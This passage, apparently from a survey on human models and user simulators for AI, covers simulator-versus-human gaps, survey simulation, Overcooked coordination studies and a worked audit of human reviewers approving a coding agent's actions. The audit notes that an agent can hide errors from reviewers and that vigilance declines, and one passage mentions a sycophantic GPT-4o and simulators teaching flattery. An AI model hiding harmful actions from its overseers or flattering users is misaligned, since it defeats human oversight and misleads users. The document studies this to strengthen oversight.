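### Different simulators and different people

The choice of model to simulate the user can change an agent's results considerably. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept the same agent on τ-bench's shop tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

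Seshadri and colleagues also had people from four countries try 18 of the tasks. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. Part of this difference is probably chance, because they sorted the tasks by the results of five simulated runs, and an agent with a 20% chance of success fails five times in a row about a third of the time. On moderately difficult tasks, the agent's success rate dropped from 60% with simulated customers to 39% with people, and chance is a less likely explanation for that drop.

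Simulators also represented some people better than others. The average gap between simulated and human success rates was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also did worse with the second group (39.4% against 50.6%), a difference that testing only with simulators would have hidden.

### Measuring the range of behaviour

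A simulator can match a population's average without representing the population. If half of all users say thank you in 30% of their messages and the other half never do, the average is 15%. A simulator in which every user says thank you in 15% of their messages would match that average exactly but include neither kind of user.

In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared the whole range of behaviour of 24 user simulators with that of real users. They had a language model extract each user's goal from real conversations about coding and writing, then had each simulator pursue those goals in new conversations with an assistant.

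A language model described how the user behaved in every conversation, real or simulated, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to the assistant. Another program turned each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions had similar numbers. The researchers then sorted all the conversations into 500 clusters. Let P be the share of real conversations in each cluster, Q the share of simulated ones, and M the average of P and Q. The gap is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*,

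½ × KL(P from M) + ½ × KL(Q from M)

where KL is the same measure of difference that Hong and colleagues used for human models. The gap is zero if real and simulated users are spread across the clusters in the same way. It grows when a simulator misses behaviour that is common among real users or invents behaviour that is rare among them.

To check that the clusters were meaningful, the researchers asked 15 people to pick the odd one out from sets of three descriptions, two from the same cluster and one from another. The participants were right 86.7% of the time.

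| | Gap on coding | Gap on writing |
|---|---|---|
| Real users compared with similar real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 combined | 0.226 | 0.459 |

Even the best simulators differed from real users much more than real users differed from each other. The real users had talked to different assistants from the one in the simulations, so some of the gap may come from the difference in assistants.

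Mehri and colleagues examined how Gemini 3.1 Pro simulated users in coding conversations. It failed to reproduce users who wrote tersely, gave orders and treated the exchange as a transaction, and it generated very enthusiastic, grateful users unlike the real ones. It did reproduce users who rejected a solution or corrected an error, so too little pushback may be more of a problem in customer service than in coding.

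They also tried combining simulators by choosing one of two at random for each conversation. This helps if the two have opposite faults. If half of real users are terse, a simulator that is terse 10% of the time and another that is terse 90% of the time are both poor, but an equal mix is terse 50% of the time, which matches real users on average. The gains were small. Combining Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 reduced the gap on coding from 0.246 to 0.226, while combining two models with similar behaviour made no improvement. Most simulators behave similarly, so adding more may contribute little variety.

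### Why a better model can be a worse simulator

In Zhou and colleagues' study, more capable models were not reliably better simulators, except in the GPT family. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the User-Sim Index, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Claude Opus 4 scored slightly lower than the older and smaller Claude 3 Haiku.

A likely reason is that developers train these models to be clear, complete and polite assistants, which makes them unlike, for example, an impatient customer who has lost an order number. Mehri and colleagues found some direct support for this in a preliminary test on writing, in which a small Qwen model resembled real users more closely before assistant training than after.

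Capability still helps with some of what a simulator must do, such as keeping track of the user's goal and the conversation, and detecting whether the assistant has succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro simulated customers poorly but was among the best at simulating people asking for help with code. A developer therefore can't choose a simulator by its general ability or by its score on a different task.

The specialised models show that talking like a user is also not enough. All four that Zhou and colleagues tested scored below the best general-purpose models, from 67.2 down to 46.9 for humanlm-opinion. But in Mehri and colleagues' study, humanlm-opinion matched the best models on coding, and UserLM-8b had the smallest gap on writing. (UserLM-8b had a head start, since its training data overlapped with the test conversations.)

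The customer-service tasks came with detailed instructions, and Zhou and colleagues think the specialised models were too weak at following them. UserLM-8b sometimes even introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The agent being tested succeeded less often with these models than with people. Developers could easily mistake a lower success rate for a sign of realism, so when an assistant does worse with a new simulator, they should check whether the simulated user was realistically difficult or just failed to explain its request.

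Successful runs can also be misleading. *UserProxyBench* (2026) found that the simulated user had violated its instructions in nearly a quarter of successful τ-bench runs.

A good score on an index doesn't rule out such faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, a different group (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) planted ten faults in simulated users, such as approving broken work, forgetting requirements or favouring one agent. They tested whether existing methods gave the faulty users lower scores. Three methods each detected five or six of the faults, and an adapted version of the User-Sim Index detected none. The comparison put the index at a disadvantage, because the researchers tested it as a single number but gave the other methods credit if any one of several measures fell. Still, all four methods missed favouritism towards one agent, which is a serious fault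 in a test meant to compare agents.

### When a rough answer is enough

Defenders of simulators reply that many uses don't require a perfect copy of a person. For example, a developer choosing between two assistants only needs to know which is better, so an error that affects both equally doesn't change the choice.

Dou and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. They compared how simulators and people rated nine assistants, split by the difficulty of the problem or the type of document. With detailed user profiles, the correlation between the two sets of rankings was 0.77 for maths tutoring and 0.70 for writing documents, up from 0.61 and 0.55 without profiles. (A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings.)

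These correlations are high enough to tell a weak assistant from a strong one, but probably not to tell two strong ones apart. In the writing task, people gave similar ratings to every assistant except two weak ones. When Dou and colleagues later used their simulators to test 18 assistants, the top seven overall each scored between 9.02 and 9.10 out of 10 on conversations about documents.

Rankings are also reliable only if the simulator's errors affect each assistant equally. Suppose assistant A is good at handling vague requests and succeeds 65% of the time with people, while assistant B needs clear instructions and succeeds 60% of the time. A simulator that always gives clear instructions might raise A to 75% and B to 80%, which reverses the ranking. A reversal is most likely when the assistants differ in a skill that the simulator makes unnecessary.

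Simulators are also useful for finding failures. If a chatbot encourages drug use with one plausible simulated user, the developer has learned something important, even if that user isn't typical. But if no simulated user triggers the failure, real users still might, because simulators miss some of what real people do.

### Simulated participants in surveys and experiments

Social scientists use language models to predict how people will answer a survey or respond to an experiment. They call the simulated people *silicon subjects*. Alignment researchers could use the same method to estimate how a change to an AI would affect its users.

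The evidence is better for experiments than for surveys. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 simulate Americans taking part in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did, but they were systematically too large. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, predicted the results of 276 field experiments with 78% accuracy, but experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas were harder to predict.

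Simulations of groups are at an earlier stage. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu et al., 2026) recreated foreign-policy experiments in which people made decisions together or advised a leader. The simulated groups moved in the same direction as the human ones in five of six comparisons. Guessing would do at least that well about 11% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not strong evidence. Zhu and colleagues recommend using simulations only to decide which experiments are worth running with people.

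Predicting an average effect is also easier than predicting who it applies to. *The AI interviewer* cites a study in which GPT-4 recreated 154 psychology experiments. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. A designer who asks whether a feature harms a vulnerable minority is usually asking about an interaction.

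Surveys are harder to simulate because the exact answers matter. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that simulated respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. In a companion piece, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith adds that the errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

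Consistent answers from a language model don't show that it answers as people do. *Consistently Wrong*, a post on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), describes a survey about plant-based meat that researchers repeated over three weeks with people and language models. The simulated samples became good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not equally good at reproducing people's results.

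A simulator can also give realistic answers but inaccurate estimates of effects. Suppose people's average support for a policy is 50 out of 100, and rises to 52 after they read a message. A simulator that predicts 60 and 62 gets the answers wrong but the effect right. One that predicts 50 and 56 gives more realistic answers, but its predicted effect is three times the real one.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found this problem in an experiment on how messages affect climate attitudes, with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three language models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple statistical models fitted to human data, but their errors in estimating the messages' effects were twice as large. Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic individual answers, as a researcher without experimental results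 would have to, made the estimated effects worse in eight of nine cases. The language models were small and fairly old, so newer ones may do better, but predicting individual answers and estimating effects would still be different goals.

One reason for the errors was that the models' answers linked beliefs too closely to actions. In the experiment, the correlation between believing in climate change and taking action was only 0.11 among people, but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers. A designer who uses a simulator to predict whether users will stop relying on an AI after reading a warning could run into the same error, because people can agree with a warning without acting on it.

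### Correcting a simulator with human data

Researchers can supplement human data with model predictions instead of replacing it. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) study ways of doing this in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*.

For example, suppose a simulator predicts that 10,000 users would rate a feature 7.0 out of 10 on average. The researchers also ask 200 randomly chosen users, whose ratings average 5.5. The simulator's predictions for those 200 average 7.1, which is 1.6 too high, so the corrected estimate for everyone is 7.0 − 1.6 = 5.4.

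The correction removes the simulator's average error, even if that error is large. The predictions improve the estimate only if they are higher for people who give higher ratings. If they aren't, the researchers can give them little or no weight and rely on the 200 answers.

### When to use a simulator, and what to report

A simulator is a good choice for finding bugs, for comparing many early versions of an AI, and for tests that could hurt human participants. It is a poor basis for claims about how often an AI will succeed with real users or how satisfied they will be. It is also risky for studying trust, skill or preferences over several months, because most of the evidence for simulators comes from single conversations.

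Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from each domain. The number of people needed depends on the size of the difference between the agents. If two agents each succeed about 60% of the time, the measured difference between them has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points with 200 human conversations per agent. At the prices Dou and colleagues paid, that would cost roughly $2,400. Confirming a difference of 3 points would take about 2,000 conversations per agent, so a developer who sees a gap that small in simulation should usually treat the agents as tied.

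The people used to tune and test a simulator should resemble the AI's future users in language, expertise and reasons for using it. For a banking assistant, that means including customers who write in dialect or are upset about a missed payment, and ideally some with a real problem to solve. The developer should check each group separately, because a simulator can be accurate on average but wrong about a minority. The developer should also test the simulator on different people from those used to tune it, since it may match only the people it was tuned on.

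Tuning can also make a simulator worse. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, its messages became less polite, as intended, but it sounded unsure about twice as often as people did, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. A developer who checked only politeness would have thought the change was an improvement.

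Researchers who publish results from simulated users should name the model that played them and include its prompt, because switching the model alone changed one agent's success rate by nearly nine points. They should also state what the simulated users knew at the start, whether they could give up, and which people they were compared with. They should report separate scores for behaviour, task success and ratings. If a check with real people gave different results from the simulation, they should report both and base any claim about real users on the human results.

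## Testing whether a human model is good enough

A realistic human model can still lead to a bad AI, and a crude one can lead to a good AI, so designers shouldn't rely on a single test. These five find different faults:

| Test | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predict behaviour that the model hasn't seen | A model that memorised its data or barely beats a simple guess | Wrong assumptions about what people want |
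| Predict behaviour after the AI changes | Patterns that held only with the old AI | Changes that nobody has tried |
| Build an AI with the model and try it with real people | Errors that make the AI worse | The reason for a good or bad result |
| Vary the model within plausible limits | Conclusions that depend on an uncertain number | Errors that nobody thought to include |
| Check small groups and long periods | Harm that an average hides, and slow changes | Groups that never take part |

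### Predicting unseen behaviour

A designer can fit the model to some of the data and use it to predict the rest. The two sets of data should come from different people, because a model can otherwise predict well by memorising individuals' habits.

A human model's score means little without something to compare it with. Suppose users accept 90% of an assistant's suggestions, so a model that always predicts acceptance is right 90% of the time. A model that scores 92% is only two percentage points better, but if colleagues who know these users well score 94%, that is half the improvement they achieve.

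Some studies provide part of this comparison. Human judges agreed with each other more often than with the preferences inferred from Google clicks, and people scored higher than all 31 simulators on the User-Sim Index. Both results show how much people resemble each other, but not how well one person can predict another. To measure that, a designer would have to give people the same information as the model and ask them what the user will do next. Predicting as well as people do isn't always enough. GPT-4 predicted the results of survey experiments at least as well as human forecasters, but it overestimated the size of the effects.

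The designer should also score the model's probabilities. Suppose users accept 90% of suggestions, and two models both predict that they will accept every one. Both models are right 90% of the time, but one gives rejection a 10% chance and the other gives it 0.1%. *Cross-entropy*, the average of −ln(the probability given to what actually happened), is lower for better models. It is 0.33 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. This matters when deciding whether the assistant needs an undo button, because the second model underestimates rejections by a factor of 100.

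Good predictions still don't reveal what people want. As Armstrong and Mindermann showed, many different sets of wants fit the same behaviour.

### Predicting behaviour after the AI changes

In 1976, Robert Lucas objected to using patterns in old data to forecast the effects of new government policies. People base their decisions partly on policy, so a new policy can change the patterns. For example, unemployment had tended to be lower when inflation was higher. But if a government permanently raised inflation to create jobs, firms would come to expect it and change their hiring decisions, and the extra jobs might not last. Fort Knox, where the US government stores gold, is a simpler example. Nobody has ever robbed it, so past data show no link between the number of guards and the number of robberies, but removing the guards could still lead to robberies.

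The same thing can happen with an AI. Suppose an assistant puts a warning on the 10% of answers it is least sure about. Users check 80% of the answers with warnings and 5% of the others. A designer who wants more checking might put a warning on every answer and expect users to check 80% of them.

But users check answers with a warning because those answers are more likely to be wrong. Say 20% of them contain an error, compared with 1% of the rest. If a check takes one minute and a missed error wastes 30, checking an answer with a warning saves five minutes on average. Once every answer has a warning, only 2.9% of them contain an error. A check still takes a minute but now prevents only 52 seconds of wasted time on average, so users have a reason to stop checking.

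Lucas's critique suggests modelling whatever stays the same under the new policy, which here is how long checks take and how much time errors waste. Marcellino and Salmon observe that some economists treat the critique as valid almost without question, while many others ignore it.

AI designers can often find out whether a human model is good enough by running an experiment that few governments could run. They fit the model to data on how people use the current assistant, write down its predictions for a new version, and give that version to a random half of users. The trial must last long enough for users to learn what has changed, because on the first day they might still check 80% of the answers. If the predictions are right, the model can handle that change and probably similar ones, but this is only weak evidence that it would work for a much more capable AI.

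### Building an AI with the model and trying it with people

A designer can also judge a human model by building an AI with it and seeing how well the AI works with real people. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used this approach in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* to test whether an AI needs a human model to cooperate with people. AIs that practised against other AIs had already beaten human experts at competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's mistake helps the AI. But in a cooperative game, a partner's mistake hurts both players, especially if the AI didn't expect it.

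They tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it for a shared score. They recorded pairs of people playing about 16 games in each of five kitchens, then trained a program, their human model, to copy the players' moves. One AI then practised with the human model, another with copies of itself, and a third with a population of other AIs. Sixty people each played all five kitchens with one of the three AIs.

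The AI trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall. It did better than the other two in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the rest. The AI that practised with itself was often inflexible. In one kitchen it used only one of the two pots and waited at it while its human partner filled the other.

The human model was not very good at predicting the real players, and was very poor in two kitchens, but training with it still produced a better partner. Carroll and colleagues considered whether practising with a clumsy imitation of a person might have helped just by exposing the AI to more varied situations, however realistic the imitation was. They thought this unlikely, but suggested that self-play might do better if a single AI had to learn many different kitchens.

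Later experiments supported the awkward explanation more than expected. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) used no human model. They trained 32 AIs separately through self-play and saved beginner, half-trained and fully trained versions of each. They then trained a new AI to cooperate with all of these versions. In a study with 114 people, it scored higher than an AI trained with a human model, and people preferred it. However, that human model came from only five recorded games per kitchen.

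*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) investigates why variety helps. In one of the original kitchens, self-play AIs averaged 163 points when each played with itself but 59 when they played with each other. The researchers then started practice games from situations that had come up when different AIs played together. The averages rose to 184 and 140, even though each AI still practised only with itself. Much of the original failure therefore came from unfamiliar situations rather than from incompatible habits. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the failure with human partners has the same cause.

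The suggestion to train in many kitchens also worked well. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained an AI through self-play in a huge variety of computer-generated kitchens. With 80 real players, it scored higher than an AI trained by Strouse and colleagues' method, even though it had never seen the test kitchens and the other AI had practised in them. An AI trained by a rival method, E3T, scored higher still, but players rated it lower and bumped into it more often.

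Human data was more useful in a harder kitchen. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) added a kitchen with two recipes, where one wrong ingredient could ruin a soup, and tested their AIs with 80 people. In this kitchen, training with a simple human model beat all the existing methods that used only simulated partners. Combining the two approaches gave the best results in both kitchens they tested. A program learned from simulated games to generate varied partners, and a small amount of human data steered it towards partners who played like people.

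An example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) suggests why human data can matter. A player who dislikes onions collects only tomatoes. An AI trained by Strouse and colleagues' method ignores this and adds onions, which makes the soup worthless. Its practice partners had all learned to maximise the game's score, so it had no experience with people who want something else.

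Studies in 2026 have continued to support varied training. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that training an AI with varied, imperfect partners also worked when it played with 40 people. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the partners and the kitchens. Their AI scored highest of the six tested with 73 people, who also rated it the most adaptable.

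Zhang and colleagues' AI also had to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what its partner does. Without this task, it did worse with unfamiliar AI partners. So the AI did learn a model of its partners, although nobody had built one from human data. None of the six AIs tested with people had trained on human data, so the study doesn't show whether such data would have helped further.

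### Judging user simulators by the assistants they produce

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, ran a similar test on language models that play users. They trained copies of one small assistant with reinforcement learning, changing only the user simulator between copies. One simulator was an ordinary language model instructed to act like a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. Two other language models scored the simulated conversations, and these scores provided the reward.

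The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a personal statement or a creative piece. Each person saw replies from two assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better reply each time. The researchers also tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real users, with language models grading the replies.

| Comparison | Chosen by people | Win rate on WildBench |
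|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing simulator, against the original assistant | 50.6% | 55.4% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against the original assistant | 58.1% | 68.4% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against the role-playing one | 57.3% | 63.9% |

People showed no detectable preference between the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator and the original assistant (the 95% confidence interval for the trained assistant's win rate was 46.5% to 54.9%). Giving the role-playing simulator real opening messages and varied personalities raised the trained assistant's WildBench win rate against the original to 61.3%, still below the 68.4% achieved with the fine-tuned simulator. Using a larger model helped the fine-tuned simulator but not the role-playing one.

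A developer who tested each assistant only with the simulator that trained it would have missed the problem. When the role-playing simulator acted as the user, the two trained assistants scored almost the same, 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100. When the fine-tuned simulator acted as the user, the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator scored 72.9 and the other scored 82.5. Testing an assistant with a simulator it wasn't trained with is therefore a cheap check to run before paying for a study with people.

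The results may not apply to every assistant. Suh and colleagues trained only one assistant with each simulator, so the confidence intervals don't account for differences between training runs. The people in the study did only writing tasks, and the choice of simulator made no significant difference to performance in maths or coding on WildBench.

### Varying the model within plausible limits

How much an error in a human model matters depends partly on the method that uses the model. Carroll and colleagues built two human models from separate halves of their recorded games, and used one to stand in for the real player. A planning program did well when it had the exact model of its partner, but got stuck in loops when it had the other model. An AI that learned by trial and error did much better with the same mismatch. A designer should therefore test the human model together with the method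 that will use it.

To test whether a human model is good enough, the designer lists its uncertain numbers and repeats the analysis with the lowest and highest plausible value of each. In the example where every answer has a warning, users have a reason to stop checking if a missed error wastes 30 minutes. If it wastes 40 minutes, checking is still worthwhile, because a check takes one minute and prevents an average of 70 seconds of wasted time. The conclusion reverses at about 34 minutes, so the designer should measure how much time errors waste before relying on the conclusion.

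The designer should repeat the analysis for each setting where the AI will work. Hong and colleagues point out that if a wrong human model causes even a small error in the inferred reward, the AI behaves very badly in some environments.

### Small groups and long periods

If an assistant saves 98% of its users ten minutes a day and wastes two hours a day for the other 2%, the average user still gains more than seven minutes. A small study might not include anyone from the 2%. The chance that n randomly chosen people include none of them is 0.98ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one, this has to be 0.05 or less, so

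n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) ≈ 148.3

and the study needs 149 people. In the first Overcooked study, about 20 people played with each AI, which gives a 33% chance of including anyone from a group that size. Suh and colleagues had at least 90 people compare each pair of assistants, which gives about 84%.

One person isn't enough to measure how the group fares. A random sample would need about 2,500 people to include 50 members of the group. If the designer knows who belongs to the group, recruiting 50 of them directly is much cheaper. If not, the designer can at least look at the worst individual results as well as the average. A larger sample won't help if members of the group never sign up. Liang and colleagues warn that users of the recruitment website they used may not represent the wider population.

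Short studies have a similar weakness. If a reviewer has one badly distracted day in 50, and such days occur independently, a trial of 20 working days has only a 33% chance of including one. The games in Liang and colleagues' study lasted 60 seconds each, so they can't show what happens when people work with an AI for months. To measure that, the designer has to follow the same people for that long.

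### Whether accuracy or usefulness should decide

Friedman judged a theory by its predictions, while Suh and colleagues judge a simulator by the assistant it produces. The two standards can conflict. Carroll and colleagues found that self-play AIs were poor at predicting people, but Strouse and colleagues used a varied group of such AIs to train a good partner for people. Carroll and colleagues had anticipated something like this, writing that human models "need not even be accurate" if together they cover the range of human behaviour.

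A worse predictor can also be the better model if its errors lead to safer decisions. Suppose an agent is about to delete some old files, and 2% of users would object. Asking first takes a minute, and deleting files that someone wanted wastes 100 minutes. One model predicts that nobody will object, and another predicts that 10% will. The first is off by two percentage points and the second by eight. But an agent using the first won't ask, which wastes two minutes per user on average, while an agent using the second will ask, which takes one. Any estimate above 1% leads to the right decision.

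However, usefulness depends on who measures it and how. E3T was the better partner by score, but players rated it worse. People's choices aren't a perfect measure either, because a simulator that taught an assistant to flatter its users might also do well in a study like Suh and colleagues'. Users in OpenAI's trial liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. A model may also stop being useful when the task changes, which was one of Hausman's reasons for examining a theory's assumptions as well as its results.

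The right standard depends on what the model is for. If its only purpose is to train an AI, the standard should be how well that AI does with real people, provided that the test measures more than what people like. A model used to make claims about people, such as how many of an agent's harmful actions a reviewer will catch, should be judged on its accuracy, because others may rely on those claims without testing what follows from them.

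### An audit of a claim about reviewers

Suppose a company lets a coding agent work on its servers and has a person approve each action. The company says that its reviewers will catch 90% of the agent's harmful actions. It cites a one-afternoon trial in which reviewers who knew about the test caught 36 of 40 planted harmful commands.

An auditor first asks what the claim covers. The company wants to use it for a year, so the 90% has to include harmful actions that are hard to see, the end of long sessions and later versions of the agent. The auditor then lists what the claim assumes:

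| Assumption | Available evidence | Test | Verdict before testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial measured the catch rate precisely | 36 of 40 is compatible with a true rate of about 77% to 96% | Plant more commands | Unproven |
| Reviewers can see the harm | All the planted commands were visible, but an agent can hide errors | Compare approval requests with a full record of the agent's actions | Unproven |
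| Reviewers are as careful in ordinary work | In Anthropic's test, only 13.6% of paid testers refused a dangerous command | Plant commands at random during ordinary work | Doubtful |
| Reviewers stay careful | In the same test, refusals were much rarer late in long sessions | Follow the same reviewers for weeks | Doubtful |
| The rate survives updates to the agent | None | Repeat the test with each new version | Untested |
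| Reviewers catch rare kinds of harm too | If one harmful action in 50 is of a certain kind, 40 random examples have a 45% chance of including none | Plant rare kinds on purpose | Untested |

Before running any tests, the auditor checks whether 90% is plausible. To catch a harmful action, the reviewer needs a request that shows the harm, has to read it and has to recognise the danger. The auditor makes three sets of guesses:

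| | Harm is visible | Reviewer reads the request | Reviewer recognises the harm | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 99% | 95% | 95% | 89% |
| Middle | 95% | 80% | 90% | 68% |
| Pessimistic | 90% | 50% | 80% | 36% |

Even the optimistic guesses don't reach 90%. The share of requests that reviewers read is the most uncertain of the three, so the auditor makes sure the next trial records it.

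For eight weeks, the company plants harmless imitations of dangerous commands at random points in ordinary work. Some are rare types, and some are hard to spot. Suppose the reviewers stop 75 of 100 in the first four weeks and 55 of 100 in the last four. They stop 65% overall, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and the rate is falling. The record shows that they also opened fewer requests in the last four weeks.

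The auditor rejects the claim. If the agent attempts 100 harmful actions in a year, the company should expect at least 35 to get through instead of 10, and more if the decline continues. The company can still report the 65% catch rate if it describes the conditions of the trial. It should also keep planting commands after the audit ends. Reviewers who know that any request might be a test may read more carefully, so stopping the tests could change the behaviour that the audit measured.

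The company could add an automated check. If the check blocks 89% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's did in tests, and reviewers stop 65% of the rest, together they stop about 96%. But if the reviewers miss everything the check misses, the total stays at 89%. To estimate the real total, the company can plant dangerous commands that it knows the check will miss and count how many the reviewers stop.
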